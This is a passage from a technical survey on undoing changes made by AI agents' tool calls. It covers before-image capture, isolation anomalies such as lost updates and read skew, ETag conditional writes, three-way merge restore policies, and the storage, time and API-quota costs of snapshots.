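The contacts keep their old `id` values, because SQL normally lets the proxy set that column. Eli's missing phone number needs no separate flag, because a saved row with an empty phone field shows that the contact existed without a number.

The copy covers only the `contacts` table. If the deletion cascades to the contacts' notes, the transaction has to save those too, and the undo has to insert them after the contacts they belong to.

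Suppose call 40 had moved Fay from the North to the Northeast, which is why the deletion included her. To undo both calls, the proxy first inserts the three rows and then sets Fay's region back to "North". If it tried to reset her region first, there would be no row to change, and the insertion would then put her back in the Northeast.

### What Planarian's test measured

Guo and colleagues tested the proxy on 50 database tasks from the BIRD-Interact benchmark. They recorded the requests an agent made to a PostgreSQL database through MCP, then replayed them with and without Planarian. Planarian took a snapshot after every request and also rolled back the sandbox and the database.

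Planarian's extra SQL statements made each MCP request take 1.3 times as long, and complete tasks took 3% longer. The slower requests accounted for less than 0.3 percentage points of that 3%, since database requests took up little of the total time. The rest came from rollbacks and from snapshots that the system could not take while the agent was waiting for the language model. These figures do not measure how often a rollback restored the database exactly.

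The method has two important limits. The prototype handles only SQL requests to a database, so programmers would have to write separate capture and undo rules for other kinds of service. Guo and colleagues also assume that no one else changes the data the agent can read or write. This may be true of a private test database, but people regularly edit a shared customer database, and a rollback could overwrite their work.

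*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares recovery systems and lists Planarian as depending on compensating actions that exist and succeed. The proxy ensures that these actions exist by refusing unsupported requests, but they can still fail, for instance if an administrator has withdrawn the agent's permission to write to the table.

### When the capture fails

The harness may be unable to save the old data because the disk is full, the read times out or the agent lacks permission to read it. If the harness lets the call through anyway, the operator may believe the change can be undone when it can't.

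The capture contract in Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility classes requires an operator who wants to treat a tool as restorable to declare what the harness will save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. The record of each decision to allow a call must include a reference to the saved copy so that someone can find it later. If the harness cannot confirm before the call that it has saved the data, the tool's original class applies. A file edit that was restorable only because of the copy may then be irreversible, in which case the suggested policy bars the agent from making it on its own.

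Waghmare and Sufi tested this on four small text files, using three recovery methods for each. When they made the capture unavailable, the edit returned to the irreversible class and the harness withheld it in all 12 cases.

They also tested a tool that runs SQL statements on an SQLite database. The tool commits each change before it returns, so a later `ROLLBACK` cannot undo it, and their registry classes the tool as irreversible. In both tests, the harness restored the changed row using values saved before the change.

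The contract depends on the harness's confirmation being accurate. Waghmare and Sufi's software checks that the harness reported a successful capture, but it doesn't make the copy or verify that it is complete. Suppose a call will delete 250 contacts and the service returns contacts in pages of 100. A harness that saves only the first page has a valid file containing less than half the data. Comparing the number of saved rows with the number the call will delete would catch this. A database transaction can make the same comparison after the deletion and roll back the deletion if the numbers differ.

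An operator can also decide how to handle calls whose reversibility is unclear. A sample policy in Revoco, an open-source project, requires a person's approval if a call is irreversible or its reversibility is unknown. Under that policy, if the prior state can't be captured, the system asks the operator to approve the call instead of silently losing the ability to undo it.

Capture may not spare operators many approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs under their policy. The runs included 59 file additions, of which only 15 met the conditions for a simulated private capture. All 15 files could be restored exactly. Treating them as restorable removed one of the 1,904 approval requests in ordinary runs and 14 requests in runs where the benchmark had planted malicious instructions. The policy still required approval for all 29 attack actions that the researchers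 could identify. But an agent following an attacker's instructions can make changes that meet the conditions for capture, and the operator would then learn of them only afterwards.

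## When the captured state is wrong or others have written since

A harness can confirm that it saved a before-image and still have saved the wrong data. Writing back even a correct before-image can do damage if someone else has changed the same data since it was saved.

### A write between the capture and the agent's write

Suppose a colleague edits contact 7823 just after the harness has copied it:

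| Time | Event | Phone number in the database | Before-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The harness reads the contact | "555-0100" | "555-0100" |
| 10:00:01 | A colleague enters a new number | "555-0177" | "555-0100" |
| 10:00:02 | The agent calls `set_phone` | "555-0199" | "555-0100" |
| 11:30:00 | The harness undoes the call | "555-0100" | "555-0100" |

The undo brings back a number that the colleague had already replaced. It should have restored "555-0177", but neither the database nor the harness's log still has that number.

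*A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) calls the general pattern a lost update, in which one transaction reads a value, another changes it, and the first then overwrites the change based on its earlier read.

The remedy is to block other writes between the capture and the agent's write. Putting both in one transaction, as Planarian's proxy does, is not always enough. The transaction's isolation level determines how far the database shields it from others running at the same time. At READ COMMITTED, PostgreSQL's default, a colleague's change can still commit between the statement that copies the row and the one that changes it. Berenson and colleagues list lost updates among the errors possible at this level.

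The transaction can prevent this by locking the rows as it copies them. It can also use snapshot isolation, where it reads the data as it was when the transaction began. It can then commit only if nobody else has since committed a change to the data it wrote. If somebody has, the database cancels the agent's write, and the harness starts again with a new capture. For deletions, PostgreSQL's `DELETE ... RETURNING *` avoids the problem because it returns exactly the rows it removed.

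### Cached, partial and masked copies

A read can also return something other than the stored data. In each row below, the harness reads contact 7823 at 10:00, the agent makes its call at 10:01, and the harness undoes the call at 11:30.

| Fault | Stored data at 10:00 | Copy the harness saves | Agent's call | After the undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached | "555-0177", entered at 9:58 | "555-0100", cached at 9:55 | `set_phone` | "555-0100" |
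| Partial | "555-0100", tags {vip}, credit 90 | "555-0100" | `delete_contact` | "555-0100", no tags, credit 0 |
| Masked | "555-0100" | "\*\*\*-0100" | `set_phone` | "\*\*\*-0100" |

The harness can avoid the cached copy by requesting a fresh one from the service. It can also have the service accept the agent's write only if the contact's current version number matches the one in the copy that was read. The cached copy has the version number from 9:55, so the service would reject the write.

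A version number doesn't help detect a partial copy, because the copy may still be up to date. According to the Kubernetes documentation, for example, a client can request only an object's metadata, which includes the current version number but not the configuration an undo would need. The harness should instead compare the fields it saved with the fields the service lists for a contact.

Faulty restores of masked fields are harder to detect. An operator who tests the undo on a spare contact by changing the number, restoring it and reading it back would miss the error, because the harness's account would read "\*\*\*-0100" before and after even if the database now contained asterisks. Someone with full access has to check the result. The harness should treat any field the service masks as not captured.

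### Two related items copied at different moments

Berenson and colleagues give an example of a transfer between two bank balances, x and y, that together hold $100. Here the harness copies one balance before the transfer and the other after it, and the agent then sets both to 0 by mistake:

| Time | Event | x | y | Saved so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The harness copies x | 50 | 50 | x = 50 |
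| 10:00:01 | A colleague moves $40 from x to y | 10 | 90 | x = 50 |
| 10:00:02 | The harness copies y | 10 | 90 | x = 50, y = 90 |
| 10:00:03 | The agent sets both to 0 | 0 | 0 | x = 50, y = 90 |
| 11:30:00 | The harness restores both | 50 | 90 | x = 50, y = 90 |

The accounts now hold a total of $140. Each saved value was correct when the harness read it, but the accounts never held both values at the same time. If the harness had copied y before the transfer and x after it, the restored total would have been $60. Berenson and colleagues call this read skew.

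Under snapshot isolation, both copies come from the same moment. Some services offer something similar, such as Kubernetes, which can return a collection of objects in one consistent list with a single version number. If a service only allows separate reads, the harness can read x, then y, then x again. If the version of x is the same both times, x still had its saved value when the harness read y, so the two copies are consistent. The agent's write should then depend on both versions.

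### A trigger that changes other data

A trigger is a procedure that a database runs automatically when certain data changes. Suppose a trigger assigns a sales representative whenever a contact's region changes. The harness has captured only the region, because that is the only field in the agent's call.

| Time | Event | Region | Representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The harness saves "North" | North | Ines, chosen by a manager |
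| 10:01 | The agent changes the region | South | Omar, set by the trigger |
| 11:30 | The harness restores the region | North | Pia, set by the trigger |

The region is right again, but Ines is no longer the contact's representative. Saving the whole row would have recorded her name, though writing the row back might not restore it. The trigger also runs during the undo and may replace Ines with Pia, the default for the North. The harness can restore the region first and the representative in a second write, then read the contact to check.

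Triggers can also change other tables, which a copy of the row does not include. The operator can look for these changes by running the call on a test copy of the database and comparing its entire contents before and after, much as EvoUndo checks changes to a harness.

### Why before-images are unsafe after another write

Even a correct before-image can become unsafe to restore. Berenson and colleagues explain this with dirty writes, in which one transaction overwrites data that another has changed but not yet committed. They describe the case with a short history:

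w1[x] w2[x] a1

Suppose a phone number starts as "555-0100". Transaction T1 changes it to "555-0199", transaction T2 changes it to "555-0177", and T1 then aborts, meaning the database cancels the transaction. The database could restore T1's before-image, "555-0100", but that would erase T2's number. It could instead leave "555-0177" in place. But if T2 then aborts as well, restoring its before-image would bring back "555-0199", the number written by the cancelled T1.

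For this reason, even the weakest locking systems hold write locks until a transaction ends. The 1992 SQL standard ruled out dirty writes only at its strictest isolation level, and Berenson and colleagues recommended ruling them out at every level.

These locks do not help with an agent's call that committed yesterday. Gray (1981) compares a committed transaction to a contract, which the parties can adjust only through further transactions.

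In a multi-agent system, the later writer may be another agent whose work depends on the change being reversed. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges that undoing one agent's work may then require coordinating with the others. It adopts conflict detection for this purpose but does not specify how it would work.

### Conditional writes

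A harness can at least avoid unknowingly erasing a later change by using a conditional write, which succeeds only if the target is still at a stated version. On the web, the version label is the ETag, which a server sends with the data. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the current HTTP standard, defines the If-Match request header, in which a client sends back the ETag it expects. If the ETag no longer matches, the server refuses the write, normally with code 412, "Precondition Failed".

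| Request | If-Match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The harness reads the contact | | "555-0100", version 7 |
| The agent sets "555-0199" | 7 | Succeeds, version 8 |
| A colleague sets "555-0177" | 8 | Succeeds, version 9 |
| The harness tries to restore "555-0100" | 8 | Refused with 412 |

The harness uses two version labels. The agent's write required version 7, so it would have failed if anyone had changed the contact since the read, and the captured state is therefore the one the write replaced. The undo requires version 8, the version the write created, so the harness has to save that label with the before-image. Ideally, the response to the agent's write includes the label. If the harness has to fetch it with a separate read, a colleague may have written first, and the harness would then save version 9 as if it were the agent's, so the undo would pass the check and erase the colleague's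 number.

Not every server checks the ETag before writing. On the HTTP working group's mailing list, Strauss notes that a server might not generate an ETag for a given item. A server that ignores If-Match carries out the write and reports success as usual. An operator can test for this by sending a write with a deliberately wrong ETag to a test record. If-Match is also optional in the interface that Akamai's *Concurrency control* describes, so a client that leaves it out can still overwrite other people's changes.

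Some ETags are "weak", meaning they may stay the same after minor changes to the content. According to http.dev's *If-Match*, the header requires strong comparison, so a weak ETag never matches and an undo that relies on one always fails. An ETag also belongs to one representation of the data, so a contact's web page and its machine-readable version can have different ETags. *Semantic Validators for HTTP*, a proposal for a new standard, would add a label shared by all representations of the same data.

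Kubernetes gives every object a `resourceVersion`. If an update contains an outdated version, Kubernetes rejects it with a conflict error, as support.tools explains. A patch, which sends only the changed fields, can overwrite someone else's change unless it includes the `resourceVersion`, according to D2iQ's *Conflict Resolution*.

An undo that restores several items needs a single check covering all of them. Suppose an agent moves $40 from x to y, leaving $10 in x and $90 in y, and a colleague then deposits $5 in y. If the harness restores each balance on the condition that that balance hasn't changed since the transfer, x goes back to $50, but the bank refuses the write to y, which stays at $95. The total is now $145 instead of $105. The harness should either restore both balances only if neither has changed, or reverse the transfer by moving $40 back from y to x.

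### When a version check is too strict

A version check can also block a harmless undo. If a colleague adds a tag to contact 7823, the contact gets a new version, and the harness can no longer restore the phone number, even though nobody else has changed it.

Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind CoAgent, address a similar problem with an agent's pending actions in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*. In their example, an agent proposes a refund of £80 when the limit is £100. The refund is still valid if the customer's name changes or the limit drops to £90, but not if the limit drops to £50 or another worker has already issued the refund. A version check would reject the refund in all four cases. Their system, ATR, records the conditions that justify an action and rechecks only those that a change affects. It gave the outcome that the developers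 had specified in all 210,000 controlled runs, which covered 15 kinds of change. This shows that ATR applies the conditions correctly, but not that developers will think of all the conditions that matter.

For an undo, the simplest such condition is that the field still has the value the agent gave it:

```sql
UPDATE contacts SET phone = '555-0100'
WHERE id = 7823 AND phone = '555-0199';
```

If the statement changes no rows, someone has changed the number or removed the contact. Adding a tag to the contact does not block the update. But the condition can be too lenient. Suppose one colleague changes the number to "555-0177" and another calls the customer, learns that "555-0199" is right after all and changes it back. The statement above would then replace a number that a person has confirmed, which a version check would have prevented.

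### Three restore policies

A harness that finds a later change can restore the before-image anyway, refuse, or try to separate the two changes. The third option is a three-way merge, which compares the after-image, the file as it was just after the agent's edit, with both the before-image and the current file. The first comparison gives the changes that would undo the agent's edit, and the second gives the edits others have made since. If the two sets of changes affect different parts of the file, the merge applies both. The harness therefore needs to record the after-image too, unless it can rebuild it from the before-image and the logged edit.

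Suppose an agent changes the payment deadline in a document, and a colleague then changes the delivery day in another paragraph:

| Version | Payment due in | Delivery day |
|---|---|---|
| Before-image | 30 days | Monday |
| After the agent's edit | 10 days | Monday |
| After the colleague's edit | 10 days | Tuesday |
| Restore always | 30 days | Monday |
| Restore only if unchanged | 10 days | Tuesday |
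| Three-way merge | 30 days | Tuesday |

Waghmare and Sufi compared these policies in the same experiment on four text files that tested failed captures. The files differed in their characters and line endings, and the researchers tried each policy on each file in four situations, for a total of 48 observations. All four files gave the same result every time:

| Situation | Restore always | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
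|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Undone | Undone | Undone |
| Later edit to another paragraph | Undone, later edit lost | Not undone, later edit kept | Undone, later edit kept |
| Later edit to the same line | Undone, later edit lost | Not undone, later edit kept | Not undone, later edit kept |
| Capture unavailable | Agent's edit withheld | Agent's edit withheld | Agent's edit withheld |

Restoring the captured state lost the later edit in all eight cases that had one. The merge undid the agent's edit in four of them and left the other four for a person to decide. These results mostly follow from how the policies work, so they don't measure how often a merge would succeed on real documents, which depends on how often people edit the same lines as the agent.

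A merge can also succeed and give a bad result. Suppose an agent renames the function `total` to `order_total`, and a colleague then adds a line elsewhere that calls `order_total`. Undoing the rename with a merge restores the name `total` but keeps the colleague's line, which now calls a function that does not exist. Lyu and colleagues warn in the CoAgent paper that line-by-line merges detect only textual conflicts and can produce code that does not compile.

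When a harness refuses an undo, it could help whoever has to decide what to do next by handling the refusal the way the system in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) handles rejected writes. That system keeps a version counter for each file, and every write must include the version number the agent expects. If the system rejects a write, it returns the file's current content and the differences since the agent last read it. It also briefly reserves the file for that agent, so that two agents cannot keep invalidating each other's work.

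### Undoing changes in SQLite and Git

Waghmare and Sufi also tested six tools for SQLite and Git in 16 scenarios. They ran each scenario with two versions of the text, which gave 32 observations, and got the same results when they repeated the whole set. Two scenarios only read data and changed nothing. The other 14 were as follows:

| Agent's change | Since then | Undo | Earlier state restored? | Later work kept? |
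|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git commit | Nothing | Soft reset | Yes | |
| Git commit that completes a merge | Nothing | Soft reset | No | |
| Git commit | Another person's commit | Soft reset | No | No |
| Git commit | Another person's commit | Refused after a check | No | Yes |
| Unstage a fully staged file | Nothing | Stage it again | Yes | |
| Unstage a partly staged file | Nothing | Stage it again | No | |
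| Create a table | Nothing | Drop it | Yes | |
| Create a table with automatic numbering | Nothing | Drop it | No | |
| Create a table | A new row in it | Drop it | Yes | No |
| Create a table | A new row in it | Refused after a check | No | Yes |
| Update a row | Nothing | `ROLLBACK` | No | |
| Update a row | Nothing | Conditional update | Yes | |
| Update a row | A change to another row | Conditional update | No | Yes |
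| Update a row | A change to the same row | Conditional update, no rows match | No | Yes |

Suppose an agent creates a table and someone else adds a row to it. Dropping the table to undo the agent's change returns the database to exactly its earlier state, but also deletes the other person's row. A harness that compared the result with its before-image would find no difference and report that the undo had succeeded.

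Dropping a table that uses SQLite's `AUTOINCREMENT` option leaves behind `sqlite_sequence`, the empty bookkeeping table described earlier. This does little harm, but SQLite does not let users drop `sqlite_sequence`.

When Git cannot finish a merge, it waits for the user to resolve the conflicts and commit. Until then, it keeps markers that identify the other branch's commit and hold a draft message. If an agent makes that commit and then undoes it with a soft reset, the branch moves back by one commit and the files stay as they are, but the markers are not restored. The next commit would therefore be an ordinary one, and Git's history would not show that the branches had been merged. Waghmare and Sufi's registry lists the commit tool as restorable, but they treat this case as an exception. Another recovery method, such as saving the markers beforehand, might still work.

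The soft reset in these tests moved the branch back one commit. When someone else had committed after the agent, the reset removed that person's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the other person's file remained on disk. The harness avoided this by first checking that the agent's commit was still the latest.

Git lets a user stage one version of a file for the next commit and then keep editing it. If an agent unstages the file, staging it again picks up the newer version. To undo this, the agent must have saved a before-image of the staged version.

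In a related experiment, researchers typed a draft into a web page, closed the tab and tried to recover the text in Chromium, Firefox and Safari. Pages that saved after every keystroke always recovered the full draft. When the capture was outdated because the page had saved only the first edit, reopening the address brought back only that edit. Restoring the closed tab recovered the full draft in Chromium and Firefox, but only the first edit in Safari.

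All of these tests used small, artificial examples that Waghmare and Sufi chose to probe particular claims. They also completed every later change before starting the undo, so they did not test simultaneous writes. This matters most for files, because a colleague may save a file after the harness has checked that it is unchanged but before the harness writes the old copy back. The SQL statement above avoids this problem by checking and writing in one operation. The tests also did not cover crashes, withdrawn permissions or expired copies.

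### Which state an undo should aim for

An undo can restore the data exactly as it was before the agent's change, or produce the data as it would be without that change. These goals are the same until somebody writes to the data again, and then they conflict. Of the six SQLite and Git scenarios with a later writer, the undo restored the earlier state in only one, the dropped table. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a test of an undo should check both that the mistake is gone and that later legitimate work is still there.

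"Exactly as before" is much easier to verify, because the harness can compare the result with the before-image. It is also a reasonable goal for a private sandbox that only the agent uses. "Without the agent's change" describes a history that never happened. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* makes the idea precise by comparing the repaired database with a hypothetical run of only the transactions that depended on the unwanted one. That requires knowing what those transactions would have done with different data, so the paper's model includes their programs as well as the operations they performed. There is no program to rerun when a colleague looked at a screen and typed in a number.

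Other people's work can depend on a bad value even if they never write to the same item. In a case that Lyu and colleagues measured on a live Kubernetes cluster, a faulty update had left three services running the wrong software image. One agent had to repair them while another set up a trial copy of one. The second agent read the bad image name 4.5 seconds into the run and created its copy at 6.1 seconds. The first agent repaired the services at 8.2 seconds. Both reported success, but the trial copy still had the bad image. No version check on the three services would have caught this, because only the repair changed them during the run. Finding the trial copy requires a record of who read the bad value, which is in neither the write log nor the before-images.

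Even with such a record, people may not want to remove every indirect effect. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* gives the example of a customer who returns a purchase. Because of the sale, the shop may have ordered more stock and added the customer to its mailing list. It is up to the shop whether to cancel the order or remove the customer from the list.

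## What capturing prior state costs

An operator pays for a before-image on every write, although people will later reverse only a few of those writes. The price has six parts, which grow with different things:

| Cost | What causes it | What it grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The harness reads the old data before each write | Number of writes |
| API quota | The service counts each of those reads as a call | Number of writes |
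| Storage | The harness keeps the old data | Amount of data changed |
| Longer locks | A transaction copies rows before it changes them | Rows per transaction |
| Engineering | Someone writes and tests capture code | Number of tools |
| Retention | The copies have to last until someone notices a mistake | Days until then |

Published figures for the added time vary widely. *DART* (2026), a paper on recovery for agents with structured tools, reports 19 milliseconds of bookkeeping in a navigation run of about 9 seconds and 46 milliseconds in a form-filling run of about 30 seconds. The largest saved copies took up 12 to 15 KB. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) reports that a sandbox that takes file snapshots added 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds per operation.

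That paper defends the delay by treating the loss of a production database as practically infinite, but this would justify any delay at all. It's more useful to compare the cost of a capture, c, with the chance p that someone will need it and the loss L that it would prevent. The capture is worthwhile if p × L is greater than c. Suppose a person needs 10 minutes to re-enter a lost record. A capture that takes 80 milliseconds then pays for itself if at least one write in 7,500 needs undoing, and one that takes 1.8 seconds if at least one in about 330 does. (This counts a second of the agent's time as equal to a second of a person's, which makes capture look more expensive than it usually is.)

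Locks matter mostly for bulk changes. If a transaction spends 4 seconds copying and locking 200,000 rows before it updates them, other users who want to edit those rows wait 4 seconds longer. Splitting the update into 100 transactions shortens each wait, but a failure can then leave the update partly finished.

### What databases pay to keep old versions

Many databases keep old versions of rows so that a long query sees the data as it was when the query began. Their use in practice shows how much overhead keeping old versions adds.

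PostgreSQL leaves the old version of an updated or deleted row in the table, where it becomes a dead row once no transaction can need it. Vacuuming, a maintenance job, later frees the space for new rows. If an agent updates 200,000 rows of 1 KB each, about 200 MB of old versions stay in the table until vacuuming frees the space. The PostgreSQL manual warns that vacuuming causes substantial disk traffic, which can slow down other users, but its chapter *Routine Vacuuming* says many installations can leave the job to an automatic background process.

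Keeping dead rows for longer slows the database down. In the mailing-list thread *Conflict detection for update_deleted in logical replication*, PostgreSQL developers tested a patch that retains them so that a replica can detect conflicting deletions. Performance fell, which the developers called expected and necessary. An operator can't rely on dead rows to undo an agent's mistake, since ordinary queries can't read them and vacuuming may remove them at any time.

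InnoDB, MySQL's default storage engine, keeps undo logs in separate storage areas (MySQL, *Undo Tablespaces*). When a program deletes a row, InnoDB physically removes it only after discarding the undo record for the deletion (MySQL, *Purge Configuration*). This clean-up, called the purge, works through a queue of undo log pages known as the history list, by default in batches of 300 pages.

A single old transaction can delay the purge because it may still need the old versions. In *When a large number of undo logs accumulate*, xu (2025) reports that history lists on production servers reached hundreds of millions of entries, and that the purge was slow even after an administrator stopped the transaction responsible. *The art of purge* attributes almost all very long history lists to long-running transactions. In *Undo Logs Not Shrinking Despite No Active Long Transactions or Open Snapshots*,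 a user reported undo files of 1.3 TB and 4.1 TB without any such transaction, but MySQL's staff could not reproduce the problem.

Oracle's database keeps undo data in a separate area and reuses the space. Suppose a report starts at 10:00, a colleague changes the phone number for contact 7823 at 10:05, and the report reaches that contact at 10:40. Oracle has to get the old number from the undo data. If undo data from other changes has overwritten it, the report fails with the error "snapshot too old". Oracle's *ORA-01555* recommends a longer retention period for this error.

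The default undo retention period is 15 minutes, according to Oracle's list of settings for one of its banking products. Oracle treats this as a target and may overwrite undo data newer than that if space runs short, so queries that need the data can fail. Oracle's *Introduction to Automatic Undo Management* describes an option that lets administrators guarantee the period, but new writes can then fail for lack of undo space.

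Oracle's Flashback features use undo data to recover from people's mistakes. Pythian's *ORA-01555* repeats Oracle's advice to set the retention period for Flashback long enough to cover the earliest moment anyone may want to return to. If people notice mistakes within a day, the period should be a day, which is 96 times the default of 15 minutes. A database that produces 1 MB of undo data per second would need 0.9 GB for 15 minutes and about 86 GB for a day.

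### Whole rows or changed fields

A program outside PostgreSQL can collect before-images from the stream of row changes that the database sends to replicas. By default, the stream identifies an updated or deleted row by its key and omits the row's other old values. The setting `REPLICA IDENTITY FULL` adds the old value of every column.

AWS's *Avoiding performance issues with REPLICA IDENTITY FULL in RDS for PostgreSQL* estimates that this setting roughly doubles the size of the log record for an update. The increase is larger for rows with long text or other large values, because PostgreSQL stores these separately and normally leaves them out of the log if they have not changed. A deletion now logs the whole row, but an insertion logs nothing extra because it has no old values.

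Golubenco (2023), in *On the performance impact of REPLICA IDENTITY FULL in Postgres*, tested the setting with many updates to rows with large values. Peak processor use rose from 30% to about 35%, and replicas fell slightly further behind. The test covered one company's own workload and did not push the server to its limit.

AWS also warns of much worse delays when a table has no primary key, because a replica may have to search the entire table for each changed row. The original database must keep its log until the replica catches up, and in severe cases the log fills the disk and the database stops accepting writes. These delays come from the missing key, since Golubenco found in PostgreSQL's source code that a replica uses the primary key if there is one, even with `REPLICA IDENTITY FULL`.

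Logging only the fields that changed takes less space. Haubenschild, Sauer and colleagues report in *Rethinking Logging, Checkpoints, and Recovery for High-Performance Storage Engines* that before-images increased their storage engine's log from 1,850 to 2,230 bytes per transaction, or about 20%. They used TPC-C, the same simulated business that Malviya used to test VoltDB. The increase was small because insertions needed no before-image, updates logged only the changed fields and deletions were rare. An agent that mostly deletes records would save much less space this way.

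### Snapshots of a whole workspace

The cost of a snapshot of a whole workspace depends on how much it copies.

Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, describe a sandbox for agents that try many solutions and keep returning to earlier points. It saves both the files and the memory of the running program. They compared it with other methods on programming tasks:

| Method | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
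|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, then rerun the commands | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox, with the saved program still in memory | 11 ms | 1.9 ms |
| DeltaBox, with the saved program on disk | 11 ms | 9.3 ms |

The first method takes so long to restore because it has to restart the agent and repeat its earlier actions. CubeSandbox and E2B save only what has changed, but each save involves an entire virtual machine, including its operating system, and the agent has to wait for it. DeltaBox saves while the agent is waiting for the language model, so the 11 milliseconds each save takes add no delay.

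Dong and colleagues based the design on how little each step changes. On average, a step altered 12.2% of the program's memory and about 0.005% of the file data. DeltaBox therefore uses copy-on-write, which copies data only when a program is about to change it:

1. To take a snapshot, DeltaBox makes the current layer of files read-only and puts an empty writable layer on top.
2. When the agent edits an old file, the new version goes into the top layer. The old version stays below and serves as a before-image.
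3. To restore the snapshot, DeltaBox switches back to the earlier layers and adds a new empty one.

The underlying file system shares unchanged 4 KB blocks between versions, so a small edit to a 1 MB file copies one or two blocks. Without this sharing, the first edit after a snapshot would copy the entire file.

The average search in the test had 26.4 saves and 27.8 restores. By the figures above, these would add about 40 seconds of waiting with E2B and 0.05 seconds with DeltaBox. An agent that rarely restores would gain less from fast restores, but it would still avoid E2B's 28 seconds of saving. Guo and colleagues measured a similar gap on system-administration tasks, where full snapshots added 20% to the running time and Planarian's added 1%.

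Keeping many snapshots still takes memory. With no limit, DeltaBox's memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 snapshots. DeltaBox can move saved programs to disk, skip snapshots after commands that only read, or delete snapshots that the search can no longer return to. Deleting snapshots suits an automated search, but not an operator who may discover a mistake the next day.

Another design reduces the work of saving state but makes restoring it slower. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a file system that records every change in a journal and marks a snapshot as a position in it. Additional snapshots don't slow down ordinary reads and writes, but restoring one takes longer as the journal grows.

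Whole snapshots also include things that before-images of individual files miss. In an example from *Returning to Development States* (2026), an agent had changed both code and a local database. A snapshot of the whole machine contained the database's state, which was missing from a list of code changes.

Full snapshots are a poor choice when other work has to survive the undo. In the 300 *EvoUndo* tests that included a later legitimate change, restoring a full snapshot erased that change every time. Local snapshots also don't cover changes on outside servers, which Dong and colleagues leave to the remote service or to compensating actions.

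Before-images require code for each tool, while workspace snapshots require code for each harness. Connecting DeltaBox to SWE-agent took about 500 lines of code, compared with about 2,200 for Codex, which runs several threads and starts other programs.

### What AgentRewind's snapshots leave out

Snapshots can also save space by leaving things out, which limits what they can restore. The appendix to *AgentRewind* is unusually specific about this:

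| Data | Saved? | After a rewind |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task files | Yes | As they were |
| `.env` files and secrets | No | As the agent left them |
| Git history in a subfolder | Yes, as a separate copy | As it was |
| Git history of the workspace's top folder | No | As the agent left it |
| Caches and build folders | No | Deleted |
| Empty folders | No | Not restored |
| File permissions other than "executable" | No | Not restored |
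| Network requests, outside services and programs | No | Unaffected |

Leaving out `.env` files, which often contain passwords, keeps secrets out of the snapshot store. But if an agent overwrites a password in one of these files, a rewind cannot restore it. The gap in Git history affected few of the benchmark's 82 tasks, since only two had a repository as their top folder. Many programmers work in such folders, so the gap may matter more in practice. Adapting AgentRewind to each harness took 150 to 300 lines of code.

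Docker's agent tool makes similar omissions. According to Docker's *Snapshots*, the tool skips files that Git ignores and new files larger than 2 MiB, and it takes no snapshots outside a Git repository. An operator should check such limits before relying on the undo command, because a skipped file, such as a large spreadsheet, may be impossible to recreate.

### A budget for one run

Suppose an agent's run makes 400 writes, each to a single record of 4 KB, and one bulk update of 200,000 rows of 1 KB. The other numbers are also made up for illustration:

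- The service allows 1,000 calls a day.
- It can read or restore one record per call, or 2,000 rows per call in bulk.
- It performs the bulk update itself in one call.
- Each read takes 80 milliseconds, whatever its size.

The harness saves every affected record and row in full:

| | Small writes | Bulk update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for the writes | 400 | 1 | 401 |
| Extra calls to read the old data | 400 | 100 | 500 |
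| Time for those reads | 32 s | 8 s | 40 s |
| Storage | 1.6 MB | 200 MB | 201.6 MB |

The bulk update accounts for 99% of the storage, and the small writes use 80% of the extra calls. The call quota is a tighter limit than storage. If the agent makes one such run a day and the operator keeps each copy for 30 days, the copies take up about 6 GB, which costs cents per month at typical cloud prices. But each run and its captures use 901 of the day's 1,000 calls.

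Reversing the entire run takes another 500 calls, 400 for the records and 100 for the rows. Only 99 are left, so the operator can't finish until the next day, and by then more people may have changed the same data. To be able to undo a run immediately, an operator has to reserve quota for it.

### Which savings are safe

There are four ways to store less and still undo a change exactly, each of which works only under a certain condition. Suppose the bulk update changes one field, where the old value takes 20 bytes and the row identifier takes 8. Of the small writes, 150 add a whole number to a balance with no limit, and another 100 replace files in a service that keeps old versions.

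| Method | Extra calls | Time | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save everything | 500 | 40 s | 201.6 MB |
| Save only the changed field in the bulk update | 500 | 40 s | 7.2 MB |
| Use exact inverses for 150 small writes | 350 | 28 s | 201.0 MB |
| Use the service's versions for 100 small writes | 400 | 32 s | 201.2 MB |
| All three savings above | 250 | 20 s | 6.2 MB |
| Save everything, but refuse the bulk update | 400 | 32 s | 1.6 MB |

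Capturing only the changed fields reduces storage but not the number of reads. The harness must identify every field that the write changes, including those changed through triggers or full replacement.

Subtracting the same amount exactly reverses an addition to these balances, whatever the starting value, so the harness can skip reading the balance first. It can't skip that read for `add_credit`, because the cap means that subtracting the same amount may not restore the original balance.

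**Service versions.** The old versions must last until someone is likely to notice a mistake, and the service may charge for keeping them.

If the harness refuses a bulk update, there is nothing to undo, but the agent does not finish its task. The harness could instead ask a person to approve the update or to back up the database first.

The harness can sometimes reuse a read the agent has already made instead of making another. This is safe if the agent read the complete record and the write is conditional on the record's version. If the agent had already read all 150 remaining small records in full, the extra calls would fall from 250 to 100.

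Skipping captures when the quota runs low is unsafe. If the harness lets the last 50 small writes through without reading the old records, it saves 50 calls. But an undo has to work backwards from the end of the run, so it would start with the writes that have no before-image.
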